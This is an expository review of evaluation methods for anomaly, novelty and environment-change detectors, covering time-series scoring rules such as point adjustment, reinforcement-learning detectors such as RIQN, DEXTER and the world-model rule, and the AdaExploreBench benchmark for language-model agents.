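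An operator may care instead about the number of interruptions. If somebody has to investigate each alarm, 20 flagged frames in a row cause one interruption, while 20 isolated ones cause 20. For this reason, *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines an alarm as an unbroken run of flagged steps. Precision and recall calculated step by step don't distinguish the two patterns.

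### Crediting a whole segment for one hit

Research on time series, such as readings from servers or spacecraft, shows how badly a scoring rule can go wrong when it mixes units. For years the standard rule in this field was point adjustment, which dates from 2018. If a detector flags any step in an anomalous segment, the evaluator counts every step in that segment as flagged. Flags outside these segments stay as they are. The evaluator then calculates F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over individual steps.

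The rule gives a hit credit for a whole segment but counts a false alarm as an error at only one step. The idea behind it is still reasonable, since one warning during a fault may be all an operator needs.

Take 100,000 steps with 50 anomalous segments of 100 steps each, so that anomalies make up 5% of the data. A program flags 2% of the steps at random. Of its 2,000 flags, about 100 fall on anomalous steps, which gives a precision of 5%, a recall of 2% and an F1 of 0.03. The chance that it hits a given segment at least once is

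$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.867.$$

Point adjustment therefore credits it with about 4,337 of the 5,000 anomalous steps, against 1,900 false ones. Precision becomes $4337/6237 \approx 0.695$, recall becomes 0.867, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.695 \times 0.867}{0.695 + 0.867} \approx 0.77.$$

A detector that flagged every step of half the segments and nothing else would score only 0.67. Guessing has this advantage only when segments are long. If the segments were 10 steps long and still made up 5% of the data, the random program would score 0.23.

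A lasting environment change is an extreme case, because everything after it is one long segment. Suppose a program raises an alarm at random in 2% of games, and each trial has 30 normal games followed by 70 changed ones. The program would raise at least one alarm after the change in 76% of trials, but its first alarm would come after the change in only 41%. Its score would therefore depend heavily on which of SAIL-ON's two definitions of a correct detection the evaluator used.

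Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in theory and in experiments in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. Under point adjustment, random scores could match or beat the best published methods. Even without the adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods. Point adjustment can't explain this second result, which suggests that the methods had learned little of use or that the benchmarks could not measure what they had learned.

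### What replaced point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of evaluation measures, discusses other repairs. One calculates precision before the adjustment, and another counts a segment only if the detector flags it within its first few steps. For the random program in the example, they give these scores:

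| Scoring rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| Point adjustment | 0.77 |
| Segment counts only if flagged in its first 10 steps | 0.23 |
| Precision calculated before adjustment | 0.09 |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 0.03 |
| No adjustment | 0.03 |

The program could adapt to PA%K by flagging more often. At a rate of 25%, it would reach the required share in most segments, but its false alarms would limit F1 to about 0.27.

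Other replacements avoid a fixed threshold. *Volume Under the Surface* (Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues, 2022) extends the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves to anomalies that last for a period of time. Its measures, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR, are now common. For example, *RATFM* (2025), which presents a detector, reports both along with ordinary F1 and rejects adjusted F1 as unrealistically generous. For F1, it sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean score in the test data. An agent could not set its threshold this way while operating, because it would need the scores of observations it had not yet made.

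*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random scores could do well on the replacement metrics. The main test used 250 time series with one anomaly each, and a random score counted as a success if it reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With a single random attempt, no metric failed badly. Random scores succeeded on 2% of the series under VUS-PR, 4% under VUS-ROC, and 11% under affiliation-F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, these figures rose to 8%, 60% and 98%.

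Repeated attempts help so much because one segment is in effect one positive case. A random score that happens to be high there gets an excellent area under the ROC curve, and with enough attempts one will. Precision stays low unless the score is also low on the far more numerous normal steps. Random scores still succeeded under VUS-PR, a precision-based measure, on a quarter of the series in another benchmark. Researchers rarely submit random scores, but they sometimes report the best of several runs, and Lyu recommends that they disclose how many they tried.

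No replacement measure satisfies everyone. Wagner and colleagues listed nine properties a measure should have, such as preferring earlier alarms and penalizing repeated alarms for the same anomaly. None of the 37 measures they analyzed had all nine. They designed two that do, but assumed that anomalies are short and rare. After a lasting change, a repeated alarm may be a useful reminder that nobody has dealt with the first.

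### A framework for data streams

*Prioritizing the Essential* (Gaudreault and Branco, 2025) addresses a related task, in which a program sorts a continuous stream of items into known classes and must notice when items of a new class appear, such as a new kind of network attack. *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams* (Gaudreault, 2026) describes the framework and its experiments in full.

Most test streams in this field start out as ordinary datasets, and whoever runs the test decides how to turn them into streams. The framework asks evaluators to report four of those decisions:

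- how much time passes between the appearance of one new class and the next;
- what share of the known items the program gets for training beforehand;
- what share of the classes is known at the start, and which ones;
- whether items of one class arrive in blocks or mixed with others.

Gaudreault varied these settings one at a time in more than 1,300 experiments with four algorithms and 24 datasets. The effects were often large and went in different directions. On two-class datasets, raising the training share from 20% to 80% lowered ECSMiner's average score by 0.23 and raised ECHO's by 0.04. Because Gaudreault had tuned the algorithms on the baseline streams, some of the losses may reflect poor tuning for the new ones. A larger training share also leaves the algorithms a shorter stream in which to recover from early mistakes. Whatever the cause, two papers could rank the algorithms differently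 because they split the same dataset differently.

For the two-class case, the framework's score combines the share $r$ of new-class items that the program recognizes as new with the share $s$ of known items that it does not mistake for new ones:

$$M_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, r s}{\beta^2 r + s}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean of the two shares, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. Neither share depends on how common new items are, so this score avoids the problem that made 95% precision look strict in NovelCraft. The program that flags 2% of steps at random scores 0.04, because a hit counts for one item only. However, a program that flags half of all items at random scores 0.5, so even a program with no skill can get a middling score.

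When there are several new classes, the program groups unfamiliar items into clusters, which the evaluator must compare with the true classes. An older measure labeled each cluster with its most common class, so a program could avoid errors between new classes by putting every new item in its own cluster. Gaudreault and Branco instead use adjusted mutual information, which is close to zero for random grouping. Many results scored near zero on this measure but between 0.4 and 1 on the older one.

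The framework also measures time to detection, the number of items of a new class that arrive before the program first labels them new. On one dataset, ECSMiner needed 2,989 items with a training share of 20% and 13,898 with a share of 80%. Part of that increase may come from counting time in new-class items. Using more known items for training leaves fewer of them in the stream, so more new-class items arrive in a stretch of the same length.

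Time to detection has no value when a program never finds the class, so averages over successes have the same bias as SAIL-ON's delay measure. It also stops at the first hit, even if that hit was lucky. A program that called every item new would get the best possible time, 1, and only its $M_\beta$ of zero would reveal the problem.

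## Comparing detectors for reinforcement learning agents

The agent that NovelCraft recorded followed a plan, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns its policy from rewards by trial and error. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several change detectors for reinforcement learning agents, and each has generally done best in its inventors' own tests. The tests differ in what input the detectors receive, how the researchers set the thresholds and when they start counting the delay, so readers have to check these details to judge how much each result shows.

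### RIQN and its tuned alarm

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early set of tests for detecting changes in an agent's environment. They trained one policy in each of seven simulated environments, including CartPole, a lunar lander and several walking robots, and recorded 10,000 normal runs in each. They then recorded 1,000 further runs for each of eight changes, introducing the change partway through each run. Half of the changes corrupted sensors, for example by fixing a reading at zero, and half altered the physics, for example by changing gravity or adding wind. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that made the agent fall or crash right away, because a crash is trivial to detect.

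Their detector is called RIQN, for recurrent implicit quantile network. It predicts each observed feature, such as a joint angle, from the features' earlier values. Instead of one best guess, it produces samples of the values that might come next. At each step the detector works as follows:

1. Five separately trained models each draw eight samples of the next observation.
2. The detector averages the absolute differences between these 40 samples and the actual observation.
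3. It subtracts a fixed amount, called the drift, so that ordinary errors do not build up, and feeds the result to CUSUM.

This version of CUSUM adds up errors instead of likelihood ratios, so it needs no model of the changed environment, but someone has to choose the drift and the threshold. Danesh and Fern used a drift of 0.0018 and a threshold of 0.01. If the errors in a normal environment happened to average 0.0020, the total would rise by 0.0002 per step and cross the threshold after about 50 steps, even though nothing had changed. Settings that suit one environment can therefore fail in another where the features are harder to predict or come in different units.

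RIQN's AUROC for sensor changes was about 0.98 or higher in six of the seven environments. Changes in physics were harder to detect, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.87. The average delay before detection was 3 to 7 steps, but the detector raised an alarm on 7% to 17% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

In CartPole, RIQN took 5.1 steps on average to flag a sensor change, but it also gave false alarms on 17% of normal steps. An alarm that went off at random on 17% of steps would take about six steps on average, so RIQN's short delay is weak evidence that it detects the change well.

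### Disturbances that are correlated in time

A smudge on a camera lens distorts one image after another in the same way. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier tests neglected such disturbances, because the noise in them was independent from step to step. They generated noise that depends on its own past:

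$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets the strength of the correlation. In the first case each value resembles the previous one, and in the second it resembles the value two steps back.

The tests add noise at different points in the loop between agent and environment. In the simplest tests, called ARTS, the observation is only noise. In ARNO, the noise distorts what the agent observes but doesn't affect the environment, as with a faulty sensor. In ARNS, the noise alters the state just before each transition, so the environment behaves differently. Noise of the same strength is present from the start of every episode, and the agent has trained with it, so the only change is that the noise becomes correlated.

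Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and $\phi$ is 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustration. Any single reading then has the same distribution before and after the change, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. A detector that scores each reading separately produces the same distribution of scores in both cases, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The change is easy to detect by looking at consecutive readings together. Before the change, a reading of 1.5 doesn't help predict the next one, but afterward the next one is probably close to 1.4, give or take 0.3. A detector designed to use this relationship would gain $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\phi^2) \approx 1.16$ nats per step, and Lorden's formula gives it a delay of about six steps for one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

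The leading detector at the time was PEDM, which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses an ensemble of models to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the prediction error. In ARTS, models trained on uncorrelated noise can at best learn to predict the average value, whatever the last reading was, so their errors look much the same after the change.

Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten readings of each observed quantity and calculates many statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighboring readings. An isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data, then scores how unusual these statistics are. An unusual case should end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. DEXTER averages the scores over all the observed quantities.

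DEXTER+C is a version of DEXTER with a CUSUM alarm. To set the alarm's threshold, the researchers ran the detector on normal episodes held out from training, noted the highest total in each, and chose a threshold that only 1% of those episodes would exceed. They gave PEDM the same kind of alarm "for a fair comparison" and called the result PEDM+C. The table shows selected results, with delay measured in steps. A delay near 200 means the alarm almost never went off.

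| Change | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Delay, PEDM+C | Delay, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 | 200 | 19.8 |
| ARTS, two-step correlation | 0.50 | 0.83 | 200 | 28.0 |
| ARNO in CartPole, medium noise, one-step | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133 | 13.1 |
| ARNO with a robot arm, medium noise, one-step | 0.84 | 0.91 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| ARNO with a robot arm, medium noise, two-step | 0.51 | 0.63 | 194 | 197 |
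| CartPole, weak steady force | 0.59 | 0.72 | 127 | 48.2 |
| CartPole, strong steady force | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 200 |

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise. With the robot arm, PEDM did reasonably well when the correlation linked neighboring steps, but no better than chance when it linked steps two apart, which makes sense for a model that uses only the previous step.

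The last two rows come from Haider and colleagues' older tests, which use changes in physics. In those tests, PEDM was much better at detecting severe changes and DEXTER at detecting minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this, because a strong push shows up in a single transition, whereas DEXTER has to fill a window with readings. They suggest using both detectors together.

DEXTER's many statistics may not be necessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 794 with the average of the ten readings and a measure of how closely the latest reading resembles the other nine. Its detector had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise, tied in one, and took about two seconds to train instead of 20 minutes.

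Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why such simple features can detect correlated noise. Detection probably relies largely on the average. When readings are independent, highs and lows cancel out, and the average of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.32. When the one-step correlation is 0.95, readings tend to stay high or low together, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.92.

DEEDEE also has a setting that DEXTER lacks, the width of its similarity measure, which the researchers tuned on 100 validation episodes. If those episodes contained the disturbances used in the tests, DEEDEE had an advantage it would not have in real use. The DEXTER scores in the comparison match those published in 2024 in all 24 cases, which suggests that the researchers reused them and that the two detectors were tested on different random episodes. DEEDEE's average lead of 0.05 in the ARNO tests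 is small enough for these differences to matter, though its lead of 0.09 in the ARNS tests is harder to dismiss.

### An alarm rule without a threshold

Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted a detector with no threshold to set. Their main version uses DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. DreamerV2 describes the current situation with a compact code $z$. It can work out probabilities for this code from the current image $x$ and from $h$, a running summary of what has happened so far. The researchers ask it for four predictions:

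- $p(z \mid h, x)$ uses both the history and the current image.
- $p(z \mid h)$ uses the history alone, so it is what the model expected before seeing the image.
- $p(z \mid h_0, x)$ uses the image with an emptied history, $h_0$.
- $p(z \mid h_0)$ uses neither.

The first prediction is the best informed, and the rule measures how far each of the others is from it. The environment counts as normal as long as

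$$D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big) \;\le\; D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big) - D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The left side is the model's surprise, meaning how much the image changed what the model expected from the history. The right side measures how much the image helps on its own, by comparing a prediction from the image alone with a prediction from nothing. The alarm goes off when the surprise is larger than this help.

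An agent with the right key tries to open a door, and the code records only whether the door is open. The model's probability that the door is open is 50% without history or image, and 90% with the history alone. The image then shows an open door. The probability is 90% with the image alone and 95% with both image and history. The detector raises no alarm because the surprise, 0.02 nats, is smaller than the image's help, 0.48 nats.

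If the lock has broken, the image shows a closed door. The image alone now gives 90% for "closed" and the full prediction gives 95%, but the history still gives 90% for "open". The image's help is 0.48 as before, but the surprise rises to 1.99, and the alarm goes off.

A strange enough image can also mislead the model. If the prediction from the image alone is further from the full prediction than a prediction from nothing would be, the right side is negative. Surprise can't be negative, so this always triggers the alarm.

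In training, DreamerV2 learns to make the left side small. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted both sides during training and found that, on average, the inequality came to hold in normal environments. They don't claim that it must hold, and they acknowledge that it could fail with no change in the environment because KL divergence is not a true distance. The rule also has an implicit setting, since it compares the surprise with exactly one times the image's help. Using twice the help would raise fewer alarms.

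Ordinary randomness is a bigger difficulty. Suppose the door has always jammed on one try in ten. A well-trained model would then predict "open" with a probability of 90%, and every jam would produce the same numbers as the broken lock and set off the alarm. If the door began to jam on three tries in ten, the rule would still respond to each jam in the same way. It doesn't count jams, so it couldn't detect that they had become more common. The rule suits environments that are nearly predictable from one step to the next, such as many video games.

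### Tests in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots

For grid worlds, Zollicoffer and colleagues used *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an extension of a popular set of small mazes called MiniGrid. NovGrid lets researchers change the rules of a maze at a chosen episode and includes 11 sample changes, such as changing which key opens a door. Balloch and colleagues call a change a barrier if it makes the best route to the goal longer, a shortcut if it makes the route shorter, and a delta if the length stays the same.

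Balloch and colleagues built NovGrid to measure how well agents recover from a change. In their example, an agent's performance collapsed when a different key began to open the door, and it took about 300,000 more training steps to level off again. They left measures of detection to future work, but their categories of change also matter for detection, because an agent is more likely to run into a barrier than to discover a shortcut such as harmless lava. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoided this complication by ensuring that the agent encountered the change in every test episode.

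They also used altered versions of four Atari games, and four simulated bodies from DeepMind Control, a collection of robot tasks. In each normal environment they trained one policy, froze it, and used it to test all the detectors. According to the main text, they recorded 300 episodes in each changed environment, but an appendix gives the amount as 50,000 steps.

The researchers compared the world-model rule with two other detectors, RIQN and PP-Mare. PP-Mare is a simpler detector that they built from the same world model. It compares the image the model predicted with the image the model reconstructs after receiving the real one, and raises an alarm if the average difference between their pixels exceeds a threshold.

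The table shows a selection of the results, with the average delay in steps first and the AUROC second.

| Change | World-model rule | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, agent teleported at random before it acts | ≤0.01; 0.99 | 0.08; 0.96 | 6.3; 0.95 |
| MiniGrid, lava around the goal | 0.11; 0.73 | 0.17; 0.77 | ≤0.01; 0.76 |
| Atari Freeway, invisible cars | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.3; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
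| Atari Boxing, one arm disabled | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| CartPole, strongly damped joints | 25.0; 0.77 | 94.5; 0.45 | 1.7; 0.52 |
| Walking robot, weak image noise | 17.6; 0.57 | 50.9; 0.41 | 2.7; 0.88 |

The world-model rule had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every normal environment. RIQN's rate was 52% in MiniGrid and averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in DeepMind Control.

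The rule's AUROC matched or beat RIQN's on all 12 Atari changes and beat it on 17 of the 24 DeepMind Control changes. RIQN did better mainly when the noise was weak. In DeepMind Control, each method had the shorter detection delay on 12 changes. CartPole with damped joints shows how a detector can have a short delay even when its scores are poor. RIQN's scores there barely distinguished the changed environment from the normal one, yet its alarm went off after 1.7 steps. Its false-alarm rate in CartPole was as high as 68%, and an alarm that goes off that often will also go off soon after a change.

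The false-alarm rates are hard to interpret. In Boxing, RIQN had a rate of 17% but took 347 steps to flag the disabled arm. If each step had an independent 17% chance of a false alarm, the first would have come within about six steps on average. Either RIQN's false alarms came in long runs, or the 17% refers to something other than steps. The unit also matters for the winning detector, because a rate of 1% per step would mean a false alarm about every 100 steps, and several of the Atari changes arrive only at step 300.

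### Does setting a threshold require knowing the changes?

Zollicoffer and colleagues object that setting a threshold by hand assumes some knowledge of the changes to come. They have RIQN particularly in mind, since its best threshold depends on whether a change will cause large or small prediction errors.

They nevertheless tuned both competitors separately for each environment "to improve the performance". RIQN's threshold was 0.1 in DeepMind Control and 0.0000001 in Freeway, which is 100,000 times lower than the one Danesh and Fern had used. In one respect this favored the competitors, because the world-model rule was not tuned. Matching a tuned competitor without any tuning is a real achievement.

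But the tuning did not hold false alarms constant. A higher threshold would have given RIQN fewer false alarms but longer delays. The published comparison of delays is between a detector that rarely gives a false alarm and one that often does. PP-Mare makes a better comparison because its false-alarm rate was at most 4% in the grid world and in Atari. In Boxing, it flagged the disabled arm in less than half the time the world-model rule needed, although PP-Mare's AUROC was lower.

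The argument of principle is also only partly right. DEXTER+C sets its threshold using normal episodes and a chosen false-alarm rate, which requires no knowledge of what will change. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained RIQN on a million normal transitions, and could have set some aside to choose its threshold in the same way. But a designer cannot use normal data to determine how many changes a threshold will miss or how long it will take to detect the rest, so adjusting the threshold to improve those figures does require examples of the changes.

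This problem doesn't affect their AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold. However, the researchers calculated those figures from the surprise alone, which is the left side of the inequality. The figures show that DreamerV2's surprise is a good novelty score, but they don't test whether the right side is a better threshold than, say, the highest surprise in 1,000 normal steps.

In the study's favor, Zollicoffer and colleagues report that they developed both of their methods before they chose Atari and DeepMind Control for testing, so they could not have shaped the methods to fit the changes tested there.

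### Inputs, policies and the start of the clock

Danesh and Fern designed RIQN for between 4 and 28 features, such as positions and speeds. Zollicoffer and colleagues ran the DeepMind Control tests on images, though they note that most researchers use positions and speeds there. All the detectors received images, which suited DreamerV2 better than RIQN. DreamerV2 is designed to compress images, while RIQN makes a separate prediction for every element of the observation. RIQN took over 1,000 times as long as the world-model rule to process each step. It might have done better on damped joints with joint angles as input, and DreamerV2's image encoder would then have been unnecessary. The results support the world-model rule for agents that see through a camera, but provide little evidence about agents with good sensors for quantities such as position and speed.

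The detectors shared one policy, so none got more favorable observations than another, but the policy also determined what they learned. RIQN trained on transitions from the finished policy, whereas DreamerV2 trains while the policy is still improving, so its training data also includes the agent's early mistakes. If a change pushes the agent off its usual path, the agent may reach states that are common in one model's training data but missing from the other's.

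A test with a disabled goal shows how large such effects can be. Zollicoffer and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it came when the agent interacted with the disabled goal. The world-model rule was right 49% of the time, because it often responded to the unfamiliar view through a doorway instead. After the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the door, the figure rose to 91%, although the rule and the change to the environment were the same. RIQN scored 21%.

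The delays are also counted from different moments. Nasvytis and colleagues count from the change itself. If a detector never responds, they record the maximum length of an episode, so a missed change counts as about 200 steps even if it came just before the end. Zollicoffer and colleagues' rule is to count from the first step at which the change is observable, but they follow it only for some changes. For a broken door, they count from when the agent tries to open it, and for the disabled arm in Boxing, from when the agent first tries to use that arm. For many other changes, they count from a fixed step. In the submarine game SeaQuest, they count from step 300, when gravity begins to strengthen, although the effect must take some time to become noticeable. The 46 steps that the world-model rule needed therefore include some with almost nothing to detect.

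### Comparing the same moment in two runs

The tests by Danesh and Fern and by Nasvytis and colleagues share a less obvious weakness, which is that they calculate AUROC by comparing scores from before and after the change in the same episodes. Many scores rise or fall over an episode for unrelated reasons. A lander, for example, touches the ground near the end, and that contact is hard to predict. A detector whose score always rises late in an episode will appear to detect changes that come in the middle.

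Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured this effect for eight detectors in a lunar lander simulation. They labeled the later part of normal episodes as "changed", though nothing had changed, and calculated AUROC as usual. A detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge scored 0.81. Five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

They then paired each changed episode with a normal one that started from the same random seed, and compared the scores at the same step in both. Over nine kinds of change, the trajectory detector's average fell from 0.90 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. PEDM's average fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, and it came first.

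PEDM was also the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, with a mean delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. This was because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal data, whereas they set most of the others at a high percentile, which is easier to exceed. When they altered how far the lander moved at each step, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while a detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of 0.90 and took 27. With a percentile threshold, PEDM would probably have been much faster but raised more false alarms.

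All of this came from one environment and one policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study that followed in November, covers 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. Every detector received the same representation of the observations and the same normal data. For nearly all of them, the threshold was the score that 5% of normal steps exceed. The researchers chose the size of each change from its measured effect on the recorded data, before running any detector on it.

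These precautions had a large effect on the results. In a pilot with one policy and the usual before-and-after comparison, giving the researchers' new detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies and paired episodes, the gain was 0.01. When scored with the before-and-after comparison, eight of the 15 detectors flagged changes in runs that had none.

The new detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state from the current one and a second to infer the current state from the next. It compares how well the two models fit, checks whether the result is unusual for that step of an episode, and averages over the last 20 steps. ACTI had the highest AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. But a version without the backward model did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that version.

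Averaging may also explain much of ACTI's lead over PEDM. In a test with a medium-sized change, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, almost exactly the size of its overall lead. The researchers describe PEDM's score as the error of a single step. Averaging is easy to add to any detector, and Nasvytis and colleagues in effect added it to PEDM when they gave it a CUSUM alarm. With the same averaging as ACTI, PEDM might have closed most of the gap.

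The study's 15 detectors include neither the world-model rule nor RIQN, so it does not show how the world-model rule compares with DEXTER or PEDM. Its main ranking also uses only the four kinds of change whose size the researchers could control in all six environments: noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. They could not control the size of two other changes, delayed observations and altered effects of a single action, in four environments each. These two were the hardest to detect in the lunar lander environment, where the best detectors scored only 0.70 and 0.64.

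## Gathering evidence of a hidden rule change in AdaExploreBench

A detector attached to a robot with a fixed policy can use only the observations that policy produces. A language-model agent can often ask its own questions, so it may miss a change by asking the wrong ones. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such agents choose their questions.

Each of the benchmark's 256 episodes gives the agent a job, such as scheduling work in a factory. For each of 96 cases, which arrive in 12 batches of eight, the agent chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. A case consists of eight numbers. A hidden rule combines three of them, called factors, into a score from −1 to 1, which determines the reward, or utility, that each action earns. The other five numbers are distractors. After batch 5, 6 or 7, a new factor replaces one of the three, and one of the other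 two reverses direction. If high values of that factor used to favor a stronger action, they now favor a weaker one, and vice versa.

Before each batch, the agent may submit up to 16 invented cases for free and see what all four actions would earn on each. After each batch, it learns what its own choices earned. The batch's cases and choices then disappear from its record, but its queries and their results stay. The agent knows that the rule may change, but only between batches. It can't reset the episode to replay an earlier moment, so its closest substitute for a controlled experiment is to query an old case again.

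### Which queries expose the change

One episode concerns a factory supervisor who can keep the current work sequence, resequence the work, authorize overtime or reroute the order. Suppose the score depends on the labor hours remaining ($L$), the trend in the line's output ($T$) and a machine's expected recovery time ($R$). After the change, a forecast of machine downtime ($U$) replaces $R$, and $T$ reverses. With each factor scaled to run from −1 to 1, and with invented weights, the rules might be

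$$s_{\text{before}} = 0.4L - 0.4T + 0.2R, \qquad s_{\text{after}} = 0.4L + 0.4T + 0.2U.$$

The best action is to keep the sequence if the score is below −0.5, resequence between −0.5 and 0, authorize overtime between 0 and 0.5, and reroute above 0.5. The agent could ask about these four cases, all with $L = 0.5$.

| Query | $T$ | $R$ | $U$ | Score before | Score after | Best action before | Best action after |
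|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Overtime | Overtime |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Resequence | Reroute |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Overtime | Overtime |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Overtime | Overtime |

The score changes by $0.8T + 0.2(U - R)$. Query A gives the same answer before and after the rule change because all three terms are zero. In query C, the reversal adds 0.2 and the loss of $R$ subtracts 0.2, so the two cancel. The best action in query D stays the same, but under the benchmark's utility formula the reward for overtime falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and the reward for rerouting rises from −0.24 to 0.07. An agent that compares only the best actions would miss these changes.

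Query B shows the reversal, and query A helps identify it. The two cases differ only in $T$, so if B's answer has changed and A's has not, the effect of $T$ must have changed.

The benchmark has three other families of rules, and changes are harder to detect in some of them. Under a conjunctive rule, the score depends only on the condition that the case is furthest from meeting. Suppose a case misses its labor threshold by 0.7 and clears its output threshold by 0.3, and the third condition is never the weakest. After the reversal, the case misses the output threshold by 0.3, but the labor shortfall still determines the score, so the answer stays the same.

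The rules contain no randomness, so if the same query returns different utilities, the rule has changed. A single mismatch is enough, as with one-step predictions in CartPole. If the answers were noisy, the agent would need to repeat its queries, and choosing informative ones would help it detect a change sooner. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that can sample only one of several data streams at each step. It shows that, as false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible detection delay depends only on the KL divergence of the most informative stream. Cycling through ten streams when only one is informative would take about ten times as long, as it did for the robot that spent one step in ten in the changed room.

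The algorithm finds the best stream by treating each log-likelihood ratio as a reward and favoring streams that might have a high average reward. It restarts periodically, because otherwise it would settle on the stream that had looked best before the change. It assumes that the observer knows the possible distributions, which an agent in AdaExploreBench has to work out.

### Four conditions that vary the evidence

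Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark in four versions. In the default version, the rule changes, past cases disappear, and queries are optional. The other three versions each change one of these features: one keeps the rule fixed, one keeps past cases visible, and one requires the agent to make a minimum number of queries before every batch.

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Choosing at random scores 0% on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100%. The last three columns below show the difference from the default in percentage points.

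| Model | Default | No change | Past cases visible | Forced queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | +12.8 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | +6.0 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | +0.1 | +15.9 | +2.0 |
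| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |

None of the eight models reached 70% in the default version. Wang and colleagues report average gains of 9.4 points with past cases visible and 6.2 points without the rule change, and an average loss of 2.0 points with forced queries. Those averages cover six models and, judging by the full results, leave out Qwen3.5-9B. Across all seven models compared, the average gains are 10.3 and 5.3 points, and the average loss with forced queries is 1.4 points, which is small enough to be chance.

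The gain in accuracy when the rule stays fixed understates how much the change hurts, because it is averaged over whole episodes and only about half of each episode comes after the change. If accuracy before the change was the same in both versions, a 6.2-point difference overall means a loss of about 12 points afterward. GPT-6 Sol's tiny gain is also misleading, because its accuracy fell after the change, as it did for every model that had been doing clearly better than chance. GPT-6 Sol made 99 distinct queries per episode in the default version and only 57 when the rule stayed fixed, and the extra queries may have offset some of the loss.

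Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason well from good evidence but are poor at finding it. Six of the seven models did better when they could see past cases, which supports the first claim. A past case reveals only the utility of the chosen action, whereas a query reveals the utility of all four, but past cases have the advantage of coming from the same source as the cases the agent must decide next. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, cut its queries from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated an old one. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on evidence from before the change that was no longer valid.

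The evidence about query quality is weaker. Forcing queries raised the average number of distinct queries per episode from 43 to 63, but the same agents chose them, and an agent without good ideas can meet a quota with poor queries. Theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from forced exploration. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that good learning algorithms soon stop trying options that look inferior, so they need forced exploration to notice when one of those options changes. But in those procedures the designer decides which options the algorithm must try, whereas Wang and colleagues set only the number of queries.

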